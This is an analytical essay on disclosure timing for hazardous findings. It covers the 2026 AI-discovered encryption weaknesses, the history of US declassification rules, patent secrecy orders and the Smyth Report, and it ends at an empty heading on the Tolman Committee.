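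The first certificate proved less than it seemed to, because Google's checking program had flaws. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company exploited them to forge certificates, including one that "proved" a circuit could do the job with no Toffoli gates, which is impossible. Google corrected the program in mid-April. The forgery didn't mean that Google's claim was false, but it exposed a weakness of this kind of partial disclosure: readers can't check the circuit themselves, as they could in an ordinary paper, so they have to trust the software that checked it.

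*Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026) reports that outsiders matched and improved on the circuits within two months. Bischoff, in the Scientific American article *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, writes that the secret lasted only a few days. She says the secrecy backfired because Google broke with the scientific custom of publishing methods, which prevented others from building on the work, and still failed to keep the method secret. By either account, the secret lasted less time than the Google team expected, although Craig Gidney, a member of the team, wrote that they "didn't expect the proofs to survive the year".

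Gidney also explains that such a secret is hard to keep because quantum circuits for different problems use the same parts, such as adders and multipliers. Multiplication uses the most resources in the elliptic-curve attack, and a better multiplier for one circuit improves the others. A team that wants to hide the attack therefore also has to hide its progress on multiplication, including in papers about other topics. Google's published figures probably made reproduction easier too, since they gave competitors exact figures to beat.

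Keeping the circuits secret could do little good in 2026, because no criminal could have used them. The largest quantum computers had just under 100 error-protected qubits in July, less than a tenth of what the attack needs. The danger will grow as the machines improve, so secrecy would have helped only if it had lasted until users had replaced the old encryption. Google's published estimate was the useful part of its disclosure, because it showed owners of vulnerable systems that they had less time than they thought.

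### Two weeks for one finding, no date for another

In July Anthropic published some cryptographic findings openly. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and another on a shortened version of AES, the cipher that protects most stored data. Neither attack affected any system in use, so delaying publication would not have protected anyone.

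Anthropic was more careful with its next results, which concerned lattices. On November 16 it sent them privately to several academic cryptographers, who later published a review as part of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). It also told the US government. The main result was a quantum attack on some lattices with a repeating structure, which the NIST standards use for speed. Anthropic published everything on November 30.

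CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which came out the same day, calls the scale of the attack "galactic". Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest version of ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The attack gains its advantage as the lattice's blocks get bigger, but both standards keep the block size fixed and get stronger by using more blocks. The reviewers expected someone to improve the attack soon, and they advised new users to choose the highest security level their systems could support. They also recommended combining methods based on different mathematics.

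The two-week wait let the reviewers check the result and prepare advice. It did not need to be long enough for a repair, because nothing in use urgently needed one. But the wait also allowed rumors to spread. *Nature* published a story about a possible breakthrough on November 26, and that weekend Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the review group's new website, which listed a statement as "Forthcoming". *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported speculation that somebody had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase felt it necessary to say that no public information confirmed this.

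On December 2, two days after the lattice papers, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the cybersecurity agency CISA announced that American AI companies had reported other discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), in its guidance the NSA listed several unapproved methods to find and remove, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but did not state that anyone had broken them. Eight technology companies endorsed the call, and Google and Mozilla sped up their own plans.

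Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on December 5 that they had made the discoveries separately, that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, and that the post-quantum standards did not share them. They named no affected algorithm and said they would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines". They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people attack widely used encryption. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's cyber security centre, which the NSA had briefed, called the discovery new and valid, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

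Neither the companies' statement nor the agencies' account of the discoveries gives a date or condition for publishing them. The companies wrote that they were consulting the government on what to disclose and when, so a schedule may exist in private. On December 3, NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring old encryption, but not for releasing the findings. Because the companies also withheld the date of discovery, outsiders can't tell how long the findings have been secret, and nobody could hold the companies to a rule such as the 90 days that software vendors get.

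A zero-knowledge proof would probably not have suited the two companies. Such a proof can hide a method, but the claim it proves must be precise enough to check. Here that would mean naming the weak algorithm, which is part of the secret.

That part may not stay hidden for long. Outsiders began guessing within hours (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, compared the methods the NSA had told operators to remove and inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256, one such curve, was "broken", a word cryptographers use for any real weakness, even one that is impractical to exploit. Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were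 affected. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the notices.

The guesses may be wrong, but the NSA could hardly avoid prompting them, because operators need to know which methods to remove first, and attackers can use the same list to decide where to look. GCHQ's secrets lasted longer in the 1970s partly because few outsiders knew there was anything to look for.

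### The request to pause

VandeHei reported for Axios on December 6 that the government's request to pause work on breaking encryption followed private talks with the laboratories. According to the summary in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, since the summer that their models were making much faster progress than expected. The laboratories had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and use it.

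VandeHei could not establish whether all the laboratories had complied. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Reuters, published by Geo News, 2026) cites two unnamed sources who said that all three had paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November. The sources also said the NSA was considering rules that would require AI company staff to have security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, let the agency see significant findings first, and make companies limit what customers could do. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. One source said that foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own discoveries.

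Delaying publication keeps a known method from attackers while defenders prepare, but pausing research also keeps defenders from learning what else is weak. There is a reasonable case for a pause if officials think the companies' security is poor, because each improvement to an attack gives a thief something better to steal. A pause works only while rivals cannot do the same research. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If those estimates are right and Chinese laboratories kept working, the pause has already used up about two thirds of the lead.

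### Who should decide, and when

Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent zero-knowledge proofs, accepts delays in publishing but not in research. She calls responsible disclosure essential when people need time to assess a threat and prepare for it (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). But she argues that cryptography became trustworthy through decades of open attempts to break it, and that slowing research at home won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the subject, though that interest doesn't obviously favor her position.

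The best evidence for her view is that two laboratories found the weaknesses independently. Anthropic and OpenAI quoted her argument approvingly in their joint statement, in the same week that Reuters' sources said both had paused such work at the NSA's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast the next day that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, is more worried about who makes that decision. He points out that NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, had said almost nothing, while the most useful technical information came from the NSA, a code-breaking agency that many cryptographers distrust. As he understands it, the academics who know the details have promised to keep them secret. He thinks this leaves others to panic and rush a replacement that could take down important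 systems.

Soghoian also raises the possibility that the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret to read other people's messages. He has no evidence that it did. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new is only weak evidence against it, because GCHQ's history shows that an intelligence agency can keep a cryptographic discovery secret for years. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose software flaws, but Soghoian considers it biased towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics behind encryption at all. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in such decisions.

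Mallory Knodel (2026) writes in *How to Respond Not if but When* that commentators should have waited for Anthropic's lattice papers instead of speculating, and that the harm came mostly from the rumours. She found it ironic that people took the creation of a group for calm, expert advice as a sign of catastrophe. Her argument is convincing for the lattice results, which were published in full after two weeks, with an independent assessment. It is harder to apply to the other findings, because nobody has promised to disclose them.

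The review group is the closest thing to a neutral judge. Its 21 members, mostly academics from the United States, Europe and Asia, serve in a personal capacity. According to CIRG, they advise on disclosing breaks, notifying those affected and planning to replace methods that fail. Otto notes that the group had not said how it chooses incidents or whether it has any formal authority, and Weis insisted that it was independent of Anthropic. In its first statement, which covers only the lattice papers, the group urges laboratories to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Publishing failed attacks would be useful even while the successful ones stay secret, because it would help defenders choose a replacement and tell attackers little beyond what to avoid.

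### Choosing a release date

The share of attackers who don't know about the withheld weaknesses will probably fall fast, which lowers the hazard of releasing them. Two laboratories have already found them, and others may do so once they have comparable models, especially now that they know the weaknesses exist. But the weaknesses will also get easier to exploit, because the obstacle, according to the laboratories, is computing power, which gets cheaper. The hazard also depends on the number of exposed targets, and so on how fast organisations move to post-quantum methods.

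The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) summarises the June order that set the dates for US government agencies. Anthropic and OpenAI set much earlier dates for themselves in December.

| Systems | Planned end of migration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | First half of 2027, critical ones sooner |
| High-value US government systems, key agreement | 2030 |
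| High-value US government systems, signatures | 2031 |
| Other US government systems | 2035 |

The companies could promise to publish their methods once they finish their own migration. That is close, they can tell when it has happened, and the promise would give them a reason to meet their target. But it would protect mainly the two companies and their customers. If they published in July 2027, most hospitals, banks and foreign governments would probably still be using the old cryptography. Adding new cryptography isn't enough either, because a website remains open to impostors who can forge an old signature as long as its visitors' browsers still accept one. A better condition would be that the major browsers and operating systems have stopped accepting the affected cryptography, which anybody can check.

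Even that would not protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA warned in December that adversaries are collecting encrypted traffic now to read it later. A spy who recorded a diplomat's messages in 2026 can decrypt them once a method becomes available, however well the embassy protects its new messages. Forged signatures, by contrast, are useless once nobody accepts the old signature method.

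The recordings are a reason for a shorter delay, because the harm from them falls slowly and waiting prevents little of it. Suppose publishing today would do 100 units of harm, 70 through systems in use and 30 through recorded messages, and secrecy does 2 units of harm a month. Migration halves the harm through systems in use every year, while the harm through recordings halves every five years as old secrets lose their value. The best release date is then about month 15, when 29 units of harm through systems and 25 through recordings remain. If all 100 units came through systems in use, as in the earlier example, it would be month 18. Waiting five years beyond month 15 would prevent only about 13 units of harm from the recordings, while the added secrecy would do 120.

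These numbers are illustrative, and a holder who thinks decrypting the recordings would be catastrophic would have a case for never publishing. However, intelligence agencies hold most of the large archives of other countries' messages, and they are also the most likely to find the weaknesses without help. They would learn less from publication than criminals, who have smaller archives but could attack systems in use.

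An early warning does protect future messages, because an organisation can switch to new encryption without knowing how the attack works. Every month it keeps using the old methods adds to the messages its adversaries have stored. The laboratories' talks with the NSA began in the summer and the public warning came in December, sooner than the companies expected, according to Axios. For messages that need to stay secret for decades, those months of silence may matter more than when the companies eventually publish their methods of attack.

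## Automatic declassification after a fixed number of years

Anthropic and OpenAI have given no date for publishing the encryption weaknesses they found in 2026. The US government does set dates for declassifying its own secrets and has tried several schedules since 1951. Its main difficulty has been that it holds far more classified documents than its staff can read.

### Limits from Truman to Reagan

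In 1951 President Truman told officials to mark secret documents, "wherever practicable", with a date or event after which they could be downgraded or declassified. President Kennedy's order of 1961 was the first to set fixed periods. According to *Security Classification of Information*, the order sorted documents into four groups. The least sensitive dropped one level every three years and were declassified after twelve. The next group dropped a level every twelve years but was never automatically declassified. Officials could exempt "extremely sensitive" documents one at a time, and some categories, such as codebreaking and nuclear weapons data, were outside the schedule.

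These schedules were easy to ignore. James David, a curator at the National Air and Space Museum, considers the early orders essentially voluntary. His *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back* (2007) cites a 1963 study of military radio needs in the Pacific, which the Defense Department should have declassified in 1975. It stayed secret until a much later programme released it.

President Nixon cut the normal limit on classification to ten years in 1972, two years after a Defense Science Board task force had recommended one to five. In 1978 President Carter cut it to six, though senior officials could set limits of up to twenty. Carter also made every agency review its permanent records once they were twenty years old. From 1980 to 1982, agencies declassified more than 100 million pages.

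President Reagan abolished the 6- and 20-year limits in 1982. Supporters of the change called the limits "artificial" and said they had "substituted for judgment" by the officials who classified the information. Officials now had to set a release date only when they could determine one. Otherwise they marked the document to show that only the agency that wrote it could decide when to release it. Over the next fourteen years the government declassified fewer than 100 million pages, at about a fifth of the earlier yearly rate. Removing the limits caused only part of the drop, because Reagan also ended the agencies' duty to review old records.

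*Security Classification of Information* quotes a reasonable objection to fixed limits, that the sensitivity of military equipment changes with events, whose timing is usually unpredictable, and not in proportion to the years that pass. The government can declassify the route of a nuclear shipment when the shipment arrives, and much of what it knows about a weapon once the weapon is deployed where rivals can watch it. These release conditions work well because someone can name the event in advance. The 1982 order was weak in cases where no one could, because no one had to look at the document again by any particular time.

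President Clinton brought back a fixed limit in 1995. Under his order, all classified records from before 1975 with permanent historical value would lose their classification in April 2000, whether or not anyone had reviewed them. Later records would lose it after 25 years.

### How the current order works

Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information*, replaced the Clinton rules in December 2009 but kept the 25-year limit. The order was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives office that supervises the system, issued new procedures under it. Officials discussed reforms in 2024, but the talks produced no new policies, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

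When classifying information, an official must set a date or event for its declassification, based on how long the information will be sensitive. If the official can't determine one, the limit is ten years, or up to 25 if the information seems to need it. The only exceptions at this stage are information that would identify a human intelligence source and key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction.

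Most classified documents take their declassification dates from earlier classification decisions. In fiscal year 2016, according to infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017), officials made 39,240 original decisions to classify information, while people copying, summarising or following such decisions made about 55 million more. Anyone who combines several classified sources must use the longest period among them, so one cautious official's 25-year mark can spread to many documents that would otherwise have had shorter limits.

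Under the next limit, a record with permanent historical value is automatically declassified on December 31 of the year it turns 25. An agency can prevent this only for specific information whose release would "clearly and demonstrably" be expected to cause one of nine kinds of harm. These concern intelligence sources and methods, weapons of mass destruction, cryptology, the latest technology in US weapons, active war plans, foreign relations, the protection of the president and other officials, current emergency plans and weak points in infrastructure, and anything a statute or treaty keeps secret.

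The agency needs approval for the exemption from the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the intelligence agencies, the National Archives and the National Security Council. At least a year before the deadline, it must describe the information to the panel, explain why it must stay secret, and propose a new date or a "specific and independently verifiable event" for release. The panel can refuse or set an earlier date, and only the president can overrule it. Without the panel's approval, the records are declassified, according to the National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification*.

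| Age of the record | Default | What can keep it secret longer |
|---|---|---|
| When classified | Date or event chosen by the official, or 10 years | A longer mark, up to 25 years |
| 25 years | Declassified | One of the nine grounds, with the panel's approval |
| 50 years | Declassified | Human sources, key designs of weapons of mass destruction, or an "extraordinary" case |
| 75 years | Declassified | Specific information, with the panel's formal approval |

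The order states that "No information may remain classified indefinitely", but an agency can ask for another exemption at 75 years, and the order sets no final limit after that. Each stage is a sunset clause, with narrower grounds for extension than the stage before.

An agency can also settle the question much earlier, in the classification guide that tells its staff what to classify and for how long. ISOO (2025) explained in a September notice that an agency may put an approved exemption directly into its guide if the information is still in active use. A new document can then be secret for up to 50 years from the day someone writes it. The agency needs the panel's specific permission to do this, except for information about human sources and weapons of mass destruction. The permission defeats much of the purpose of the 25-year limit, because an official reviewing a record in its 24th year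 knows whether the weapon it describes is still in service, while someone writing a guide has to guess decades ahead.

Large groups of records never reach these stages. The order covers only records that archivists have judged permanently valuable, about 8 percent of all classified records, according to David. eCFR's *Declassification*, the regulation that implements the order, excludes records whose value nobody has yet assessed, so an agency can postpone the deadline by not assessing them. The order also excludes Restricted Data, the nuclear weapons information that a statute makes secret.

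### What happened at the deadlines

Clinton expected agencies to sample old files or release them in bulk, but almost all of them read every line. When it became clear that they would miss the April 2000 deadline, Clinton moved it to October 2001, and to April 2003 for records that concerned more than one agency. Few agencies could meet those dates either, so in 2003 President George W. Bush extended the deadline to the end of 2006. Obama's 2009 order dropped another deadline, for records that agencies had passed to each other for review.

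Bush also added four new reasons for delay, which an agency could combine. Microfilm and similar formats got five extra years, and records involving several agencies got three. The deadline for a roll of army microfilm from 1962 that also concerned the State Department moved from 2006 to 2014, when the roll was 52 years old. Another rule let an agency hold a whole file until its newest page turned 25. One Defense Department collection on foreign military bases ran from 1944 to 1991, so its oldest pages were not due until 2016, when they were 72 years old.

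Referral between agencies was one of three practices that slowed the work further. Each agency alone may declassify information that it originated or that concerns its operations (David, *Can We Finally See Those Records?*, 2013). If the navy holds a file that mentions air force equipment, it has to send the file to the air force and wait. In July 2026 ISOO was still issuing instructions on what reviewers should send to the State Department (*Updated Department of State Declassification Referral Waiver*, 2026).

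The second practice was "pass-fail" review, in which one sensitive word keeps a whole document secret. It is quicker than blacking out the word, and every agency except the CIA used it. As a result, reviewers declassified none of the 4.5 million pages in a National Archives backlog that contained specially protected intelligence information.

Reviewers had accidentally released some nuclear weapons information, so in 1998 Congress required a page-by-page search of any group of files unless the agency certified that the files were highly unlikely to contain such information. Agencies certified very few groups. By 2012 this requirement was the main reason the National Archives expected to miss its own deadline for clearing a backlog of 361 million pages.

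Agencies could also apply to exempt whole series of files without reviewing their contents. In 1998 the White House let the CIA exempt 94.5 million pages, 60 percent of its records subject to the order. The FBI obtained an exemption for everything it held, on the ground that release would "almost invariably" breach privacy law. In 2006, after a preliminary look at its older records, the FBI concluded that it didn't need a blanket exemption.

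The FBI then let 270 million pages be declassified automatically at the end of that year. David found no other records that had been declassified this way. At every other agency, staff had apparently reviewed the records or the agency had grounds for delay. Readers still couldn't see the FBI's pages until someone had checked them for private information.

The 25-year limit has therefore worked mainly as a deadline for reviewing records, and in that role it was a considerable success. ISOO counted about 1.3 billion pages declassified from 1995 to 2011, compared with fewer than 100 million in the fourteen years under Reagan's order. David doubts the exact figure, because several agencies probably counted the same document and some counted pages that had never been secret. But double counting cannot explain a gap of more than tenfold.

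How much the public gained depended on the agency:

| Agency, 1995–2011 | Pages reviewed | Pages declassified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | 102 million | 86 million | 84% |
| Army | 295 million | 188 million | 64% |
| Navy | 592 million | 371 million | 63% |
| Air Force | 108 million | 44 million | 41% |
| CIA | 170 million | 37 million | 22% |
| Department of Energy | 15 million | 1 million | 7% |

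The Department of Energy's low share is unsurprising, since the department keeps the nuclear secrets that the order doesn't cover. The documents that historians most wanted were also slow to appear, and most of the pages made available were routine papers from lower-level offices. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird's files from 1969 to 1973 were due for declassification in 2006, but under a separate rule on record storage they could not move to the National Archives until 2014.

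The system is still short of staff. Agencies reported the equivalent of 390 full-time employees working on automatic declassification in fiscal year 2024. The appeals panel also hears from people whose requests for particular documents have failed, and ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) counts more than 1,200 appeals waiting, over half of them because an agency missed its deadline for answering. ISOO's new procedures let the panel send such cases back to the agency, which may shorten the panel's queue but returns the requests to the offices that failed to answer them.

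Records created in 2001 reach the limit on December 31, 2026. The Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB), which advises the president, has pressed agencies to prepare for that deadline on records about the September 11 attacks.

### Letting secrecy lapse without review

Steven Aftergood, who has long written about government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a maximum age for classification in *A “Drop Dead” Date for Classified Info* (2021). At that age, a document's classification would lapse without anyone reading the document, stamping it or searching it for exempt passages.

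Steven Garfinkel, who directed ISOO in the 1990s, suggested automatic declassification after 40 years because his office had found that reviewers released "far more than 99 percent" of material that old. The first draft of Clinton's order contained such a limit. Campaigners for openness, including Aftergood, argued that 40 years was too long, and the final order set the limit at 25. But the shorter limit came with the nine exemptions, and agencies then had to search every file for exempt information. Aftergood now thinks the original idea had many advantages.

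A rough calculation suggests the campaigners may have gained little. In fiscal year 2016 agencies reviewed 102 million pages and declassified 44 million, or 43 percent. If they released that share at 25 years and everything else at 50, the average page would come out at about 39 years, almost the same as under Garfinkel's rule, and the government would also have paid for the reviews. Agencies had declassified a larger share by 2005, 1.1 billion of the 1.5 billion pages they had reviewed, which would give an average of about 32 years. Both averages are probably too high, because some of the withheld pages will come out before they turn 50, but the pages that agencies withhold longest are often the most interesting.

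Aftergood accepts two limits on the proposal. A statute prevents the president from declassifying nuclear weapons information by order, and some treaties require secrecy. He also concedes that a document more than forty years old might still be dangerous, and would allow rare exceptions. He argues that the remaining risk is tolerable, since foreign governments have already broken into many American computer systems.

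That last argument is weak for the documents that matter most, because a rival that has stolen some secrets doesn't have all of them, and a public release also reaches people who have stolen nothing. Garfinkel's figure has a similar problem. If reviewers would withhold even half a percent of old material, letting secrecy lapse without review would release 500,000 sensitive pages out of every 100 million. The harm would be concentrated in those pages, which might name an informant whose children are alive or describe how to build a weapon. Someone would have to find these rare exceptions, which is the work the proposal was meant to avoid. The proposal is strongest for categories of records in which reviewers almost never find anything sensitive.

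### Patent secrecy orders

Under the Invention Secrecy Act, a secrecy order on a patent application lasts at most one year, except during wartime or a declared national emergency. The patent office renews the order for another year if the agency that requested it states that the national interest still requires secrecy.

According to patent office figures obtained by the Federation of American Scientists, about 5,600 secrecy orders were in force at the start of fiscal year 2016. During the year, agencies lifted only about 20 of them and kept the rest in force, while the office issued about 120 new ones. At that rate, nine in ten orders would still be in force after 25 years, and the average order would last about 280 years.

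One year's figures can't show whether agencies renew without thinking. An invention useful in a weapon may stay sensitive for decades, and the agencies may have chosen well which inventions to keep secret. But the rules make renewal very easy, because an agency only has to state that secrecy is still necessary and doesn't need a panel of other agencies to agree. The applicant may appeal, but an inventor who can't discuss the invention will struggle to show that rivals already know about it. By contrast, an agency that wants to keep a 25-year-old record secret has to argue its case to outsiders and propose a new release date. A one-year limit that is easy to renew can thus keep information secret for longer than a 25-year limit that is hard to extend.

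The act would affect an AI developer only if the developer applied for a patent, so it would not cover a training method that a company keeps as a trade secret.

### From government records to AI findings

The most obvious obstacle to copying the 25-year rule is its length. Open-weight models have recently matched the best closed ones after roughly three to twelve months, so findings would almost always become public before the limit expired. Even the order's ten-year default is longer than large language models have existed.

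Suppose an NSA official wrote and classified a memo about the encryption weaknesses in December 2026. With the default mark, it would stay secret until December 2036. With the longest ordinary mark, it would stay secret until the end of 2051, or until 2076 if the panel accepted that release would harm American cryptology. By then the memo would probably interest only historians. Automatic declassification exists to let citizens find out what their government did, and a delay of decades is tolerable for that purpose. But a hazardous finding is withheld to give defenders time, and they need to know about it much sooner.

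The rule also applies to individual records, even though the danger of a finding comes from the idea, so the clock starts again with each new document. If another official, following an agency guide, described the same weaknesses in 2036, that memo could stay classified until 2061, although the first might already be public. The order tells agencies to review their guides periodically and to declassify information as soon as it no longer meets the standard, but both duties depend on someone noticing that it no longer does.

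The order also states that an unauthorised disclosure of the same or similar information does not automatically declassify it. This is sensible because officials who confirmed a leak would tell adversaries that it was accurate. It would be a poor rule for AI findings, because silence after a rival has published mainly hurts defenders. An AI developer would do better to make public rediscovery a trigger for release.

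Another difference is that the order covers only government information, so the NSA could classify its own memo but normally not Anthropic's or OpenAI's notes. The companies could publish the method while the government's account of it was still secret, or keep their notes secret long after that account was public.

The procedure is a more useful model for AI research than the number of years. The order requires the holder to choose a release date or event at the start. Anyone who wants more time must ask in advance, describe the information narrowly and propose an event that outsiders can verify. A body other than the holder decides, and secrecy ends if the holder does nothing. An AI developer could adopt these rules with a six-month limit, but the panel would be harder to copy. Its members come from agencies that keep secrets themselves, and a panel drawn from AI companies would have a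 similar bias toward secrecy, as well as a commercial interest in what competitors publish.

A developer could review its secrets much more easily than the government could. Agencies had to read billions of pages because they had never listed which secrets were in them. A laboratory that records each hazardous finding when it decides to withhold it might have a few dozen entries, or a few thousand if it counts software flaws, and could review the important ones every few months.

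Automatic declassification would still face the problem of shared ownership. Under the 2009 US executive order on classification, an agency that receives another agency's file from the National Archives' declassification centre has one year to object to its release, after which it loses the right to object. Anthropic, OpenAI and the NSA all have a stake in the encryption weaknesses. Without a similar rule, whichever of them was most reluctant or slowest to reply could decide how long the methods stay secret.

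## The Smyth Report and nuclear secrets with no expiry date

Nuclear weapons secrets fall outside the 25-year rule and have no expiry date. Since 1945, officials have decided case by case which of them to release, so their decisions show how long such information stays dangerous. They began on August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, when the War Department published a book-length account of how the United States had built the atomic bomb.

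### Writing the Smyth Report

Henry DeWolf Smyth, who chaired Princeton's physics department and advised the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, wrote the report. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, a 1962 article, he recalled discussing the idea with colleagues in 1943 and receiving the assignment in March 1944. He did not know until the end whether the report would be published, and President Truman decided only after the bombs had fallen.

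Two groups wanted the report for opposite reasons. Some of the scientists in charge wanted citizens to understand a weapon that would change world politics. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American war research, told the secretary of war that the public should get "a rather detailed history", according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know*. The officials responsible for secrecy thought too many people knew about the project for complete silence to last, so they wanted an official account to set the limit on what anyone could say.

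In the preface to his 1945 report, Smyth argues that citizens can make wise decisions about national policy only if they are informed. In the foreword, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, threatens anyone who discloses more than the report does with "severe penalties under the Espionage Act".

Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientist who advised Groves, wrote the rules for what to include. According to *Security Classification of Information*, a fact had to pass at least one of two tests in each of three groups:

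| Group | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Readers need it to understand the project | It is of real scientific interest and would help American researchers |
| What others know | Competent scientists generally know it | They could work it out from what they know, plus the fact that the project succeeded |
| Danger | It has no real bearing on making bombs | Fifteen scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year |

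The last test asks reviewers to estimate how long rediscovery would take. It specifies the number of people, their equipment and a time limit, so reviewers who disagreed could at least argue about the same question. A laboratory today can investigate that question more easily by giving a problem repeatedly to public AI models.

Tolman checked the final draft paragraph by paragraph. According to Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, the editors kept the basic nuclear physics in the chapter on the laboratory that designed the bomb, but removed the engineering of the weapon, the metallurgy and apparently much of the chemistry. Groves cut the metallurgy and chemistry because an ordinary scientist could not do such work without materials that were unavailable. In effect, the editors published what outsiders could work out without scarce materials. They also added more names,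 because Groves feared that people who felt cheated of credit would reveal secrets while claiming it.

Removing one sentence from the Smyth Report probably drew attention to it. The sentence appeared in the army's first edition and mentioned an unforeseen effect that had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. Princeton University Press left it out of its edition a month later. The Russian translation mostly followed the Princeton edition but included the missing sentence. In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish concluded that a Soviet specialist had compared the two versions closely.

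### Whether the report helped the Soviet Union

David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over the bomb programme in 1947, called the report a serious breach of security. President Eisenhower thought it gave away too many details for no useful purpose. James Chadwick, the leading British scientist on the project, had also worried about it but approved its release after estimating that it would save a foreign government no more than three months.

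The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010), the historian Michael Gordin argued that published sources, above all the Smyth Report, had given Soviet scientists most of the information they needed. These sources described how many plants to build, the order of the processes and what factory workers had to know. Soviet officials translated this material and distributed it widely. Spies supplied about 1,000 more pages, but these were incomplete and often out of date, and didn't show how large the factories should be. Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief who ran the project, let only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies see the spies' material.

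David Holloway, another historian of the Soviet bomb, gives the spies more weight. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), he describes the first Soviet bomb as a copy of an American design that a spy had passed on. He adds that Soviet physicists had been working on chain reactions since 1939 and could probably have built a bomb without the stolen papers, though more slowly.

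Both historians agree that uranium was a greater obstacle than information. In August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where they would get enough of it. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme, and about half of them were looking for uranium or mining it. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, thought that 100 tons of uranium oxide found in Germany had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. He had promised that a bomb would be ready in 1947, but difficulties in producing plutonium and enriched uranium delayed the test by two years.

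Information speeds up a project only if it shortens the step that finishes last. If designing a bomb takes two years and making its fuel takes four, and both start on the same day, halving the design time would not make the bomb ready any sooner. The Smyth Report could have helped most by showing which ways of making fuel worked. Harold Urey, who had led part of the American work on enriching uranium, argued in 1945 that other countries could now proceed with confidence, whereas the Americans had tried many methods and discarded some. But according to Holloway, the Soviet Union was in such a hurry that it pursued every method anyway. Chadwick's estimate of three months may therefore be about right, although nobody can test it.

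Groves told Congress in 1945 that the big secret had been "the fact that the thing went off". The physicist Leo Szilard said that using the bomb had revealed half of its scientific secrets, and that the Smyth Report had revealed half of the rest. Smyth argued in 1962 that neither his report nor the spies had mattered much compared with knowledge of the basic principles and the certainty that a bomb would work. He noted that the Soviet Union had quickly built a hydrogen bomb even though the United States had never officially released information on it. Smyth had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Holloway's account of the delays supports it.

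Graham (2025) argues nearly the opposite in *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*. She says the report deliberately misled readers by concentrating on physics and leaving out the chemists, metallurgists and engineers who solved the harder problems, and that this made it harder for other countries to build a bomb. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, replied that the report was accurate and was meant to show project staff and journalists where the limits of secrecy were. Von Hippel is probably right about the intention, because Wellerstein's evidence shows that the editors left out certain subjects to protect them, not to mislead foreign scientists. Graham's point about the public is stronger, since many people still think of the bomb as the work of a few physicists. But she gives no evidence that the omissions misled Soviet scientists, and Gordin thinks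 those scientists learned a good deal by noticing what was missing.

American forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb ranged from two years to never, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Groves settled on twenty years, partly because he had gained control of about 97 percent of the world's known uranium. That control was classified, so he could not use it to defend his estimate. Many physicists guessed about five years because they knew how good their Soviet colleagues were. Groves was wrong because other deposits existed, and the Soviet Union found large ones in its zone of Germany in 1946. A committee that sets release dates for AI findings could have the same difficulty, since the best evidence about how soon rivals will catch up may also be secret.

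### The Tolman Committee

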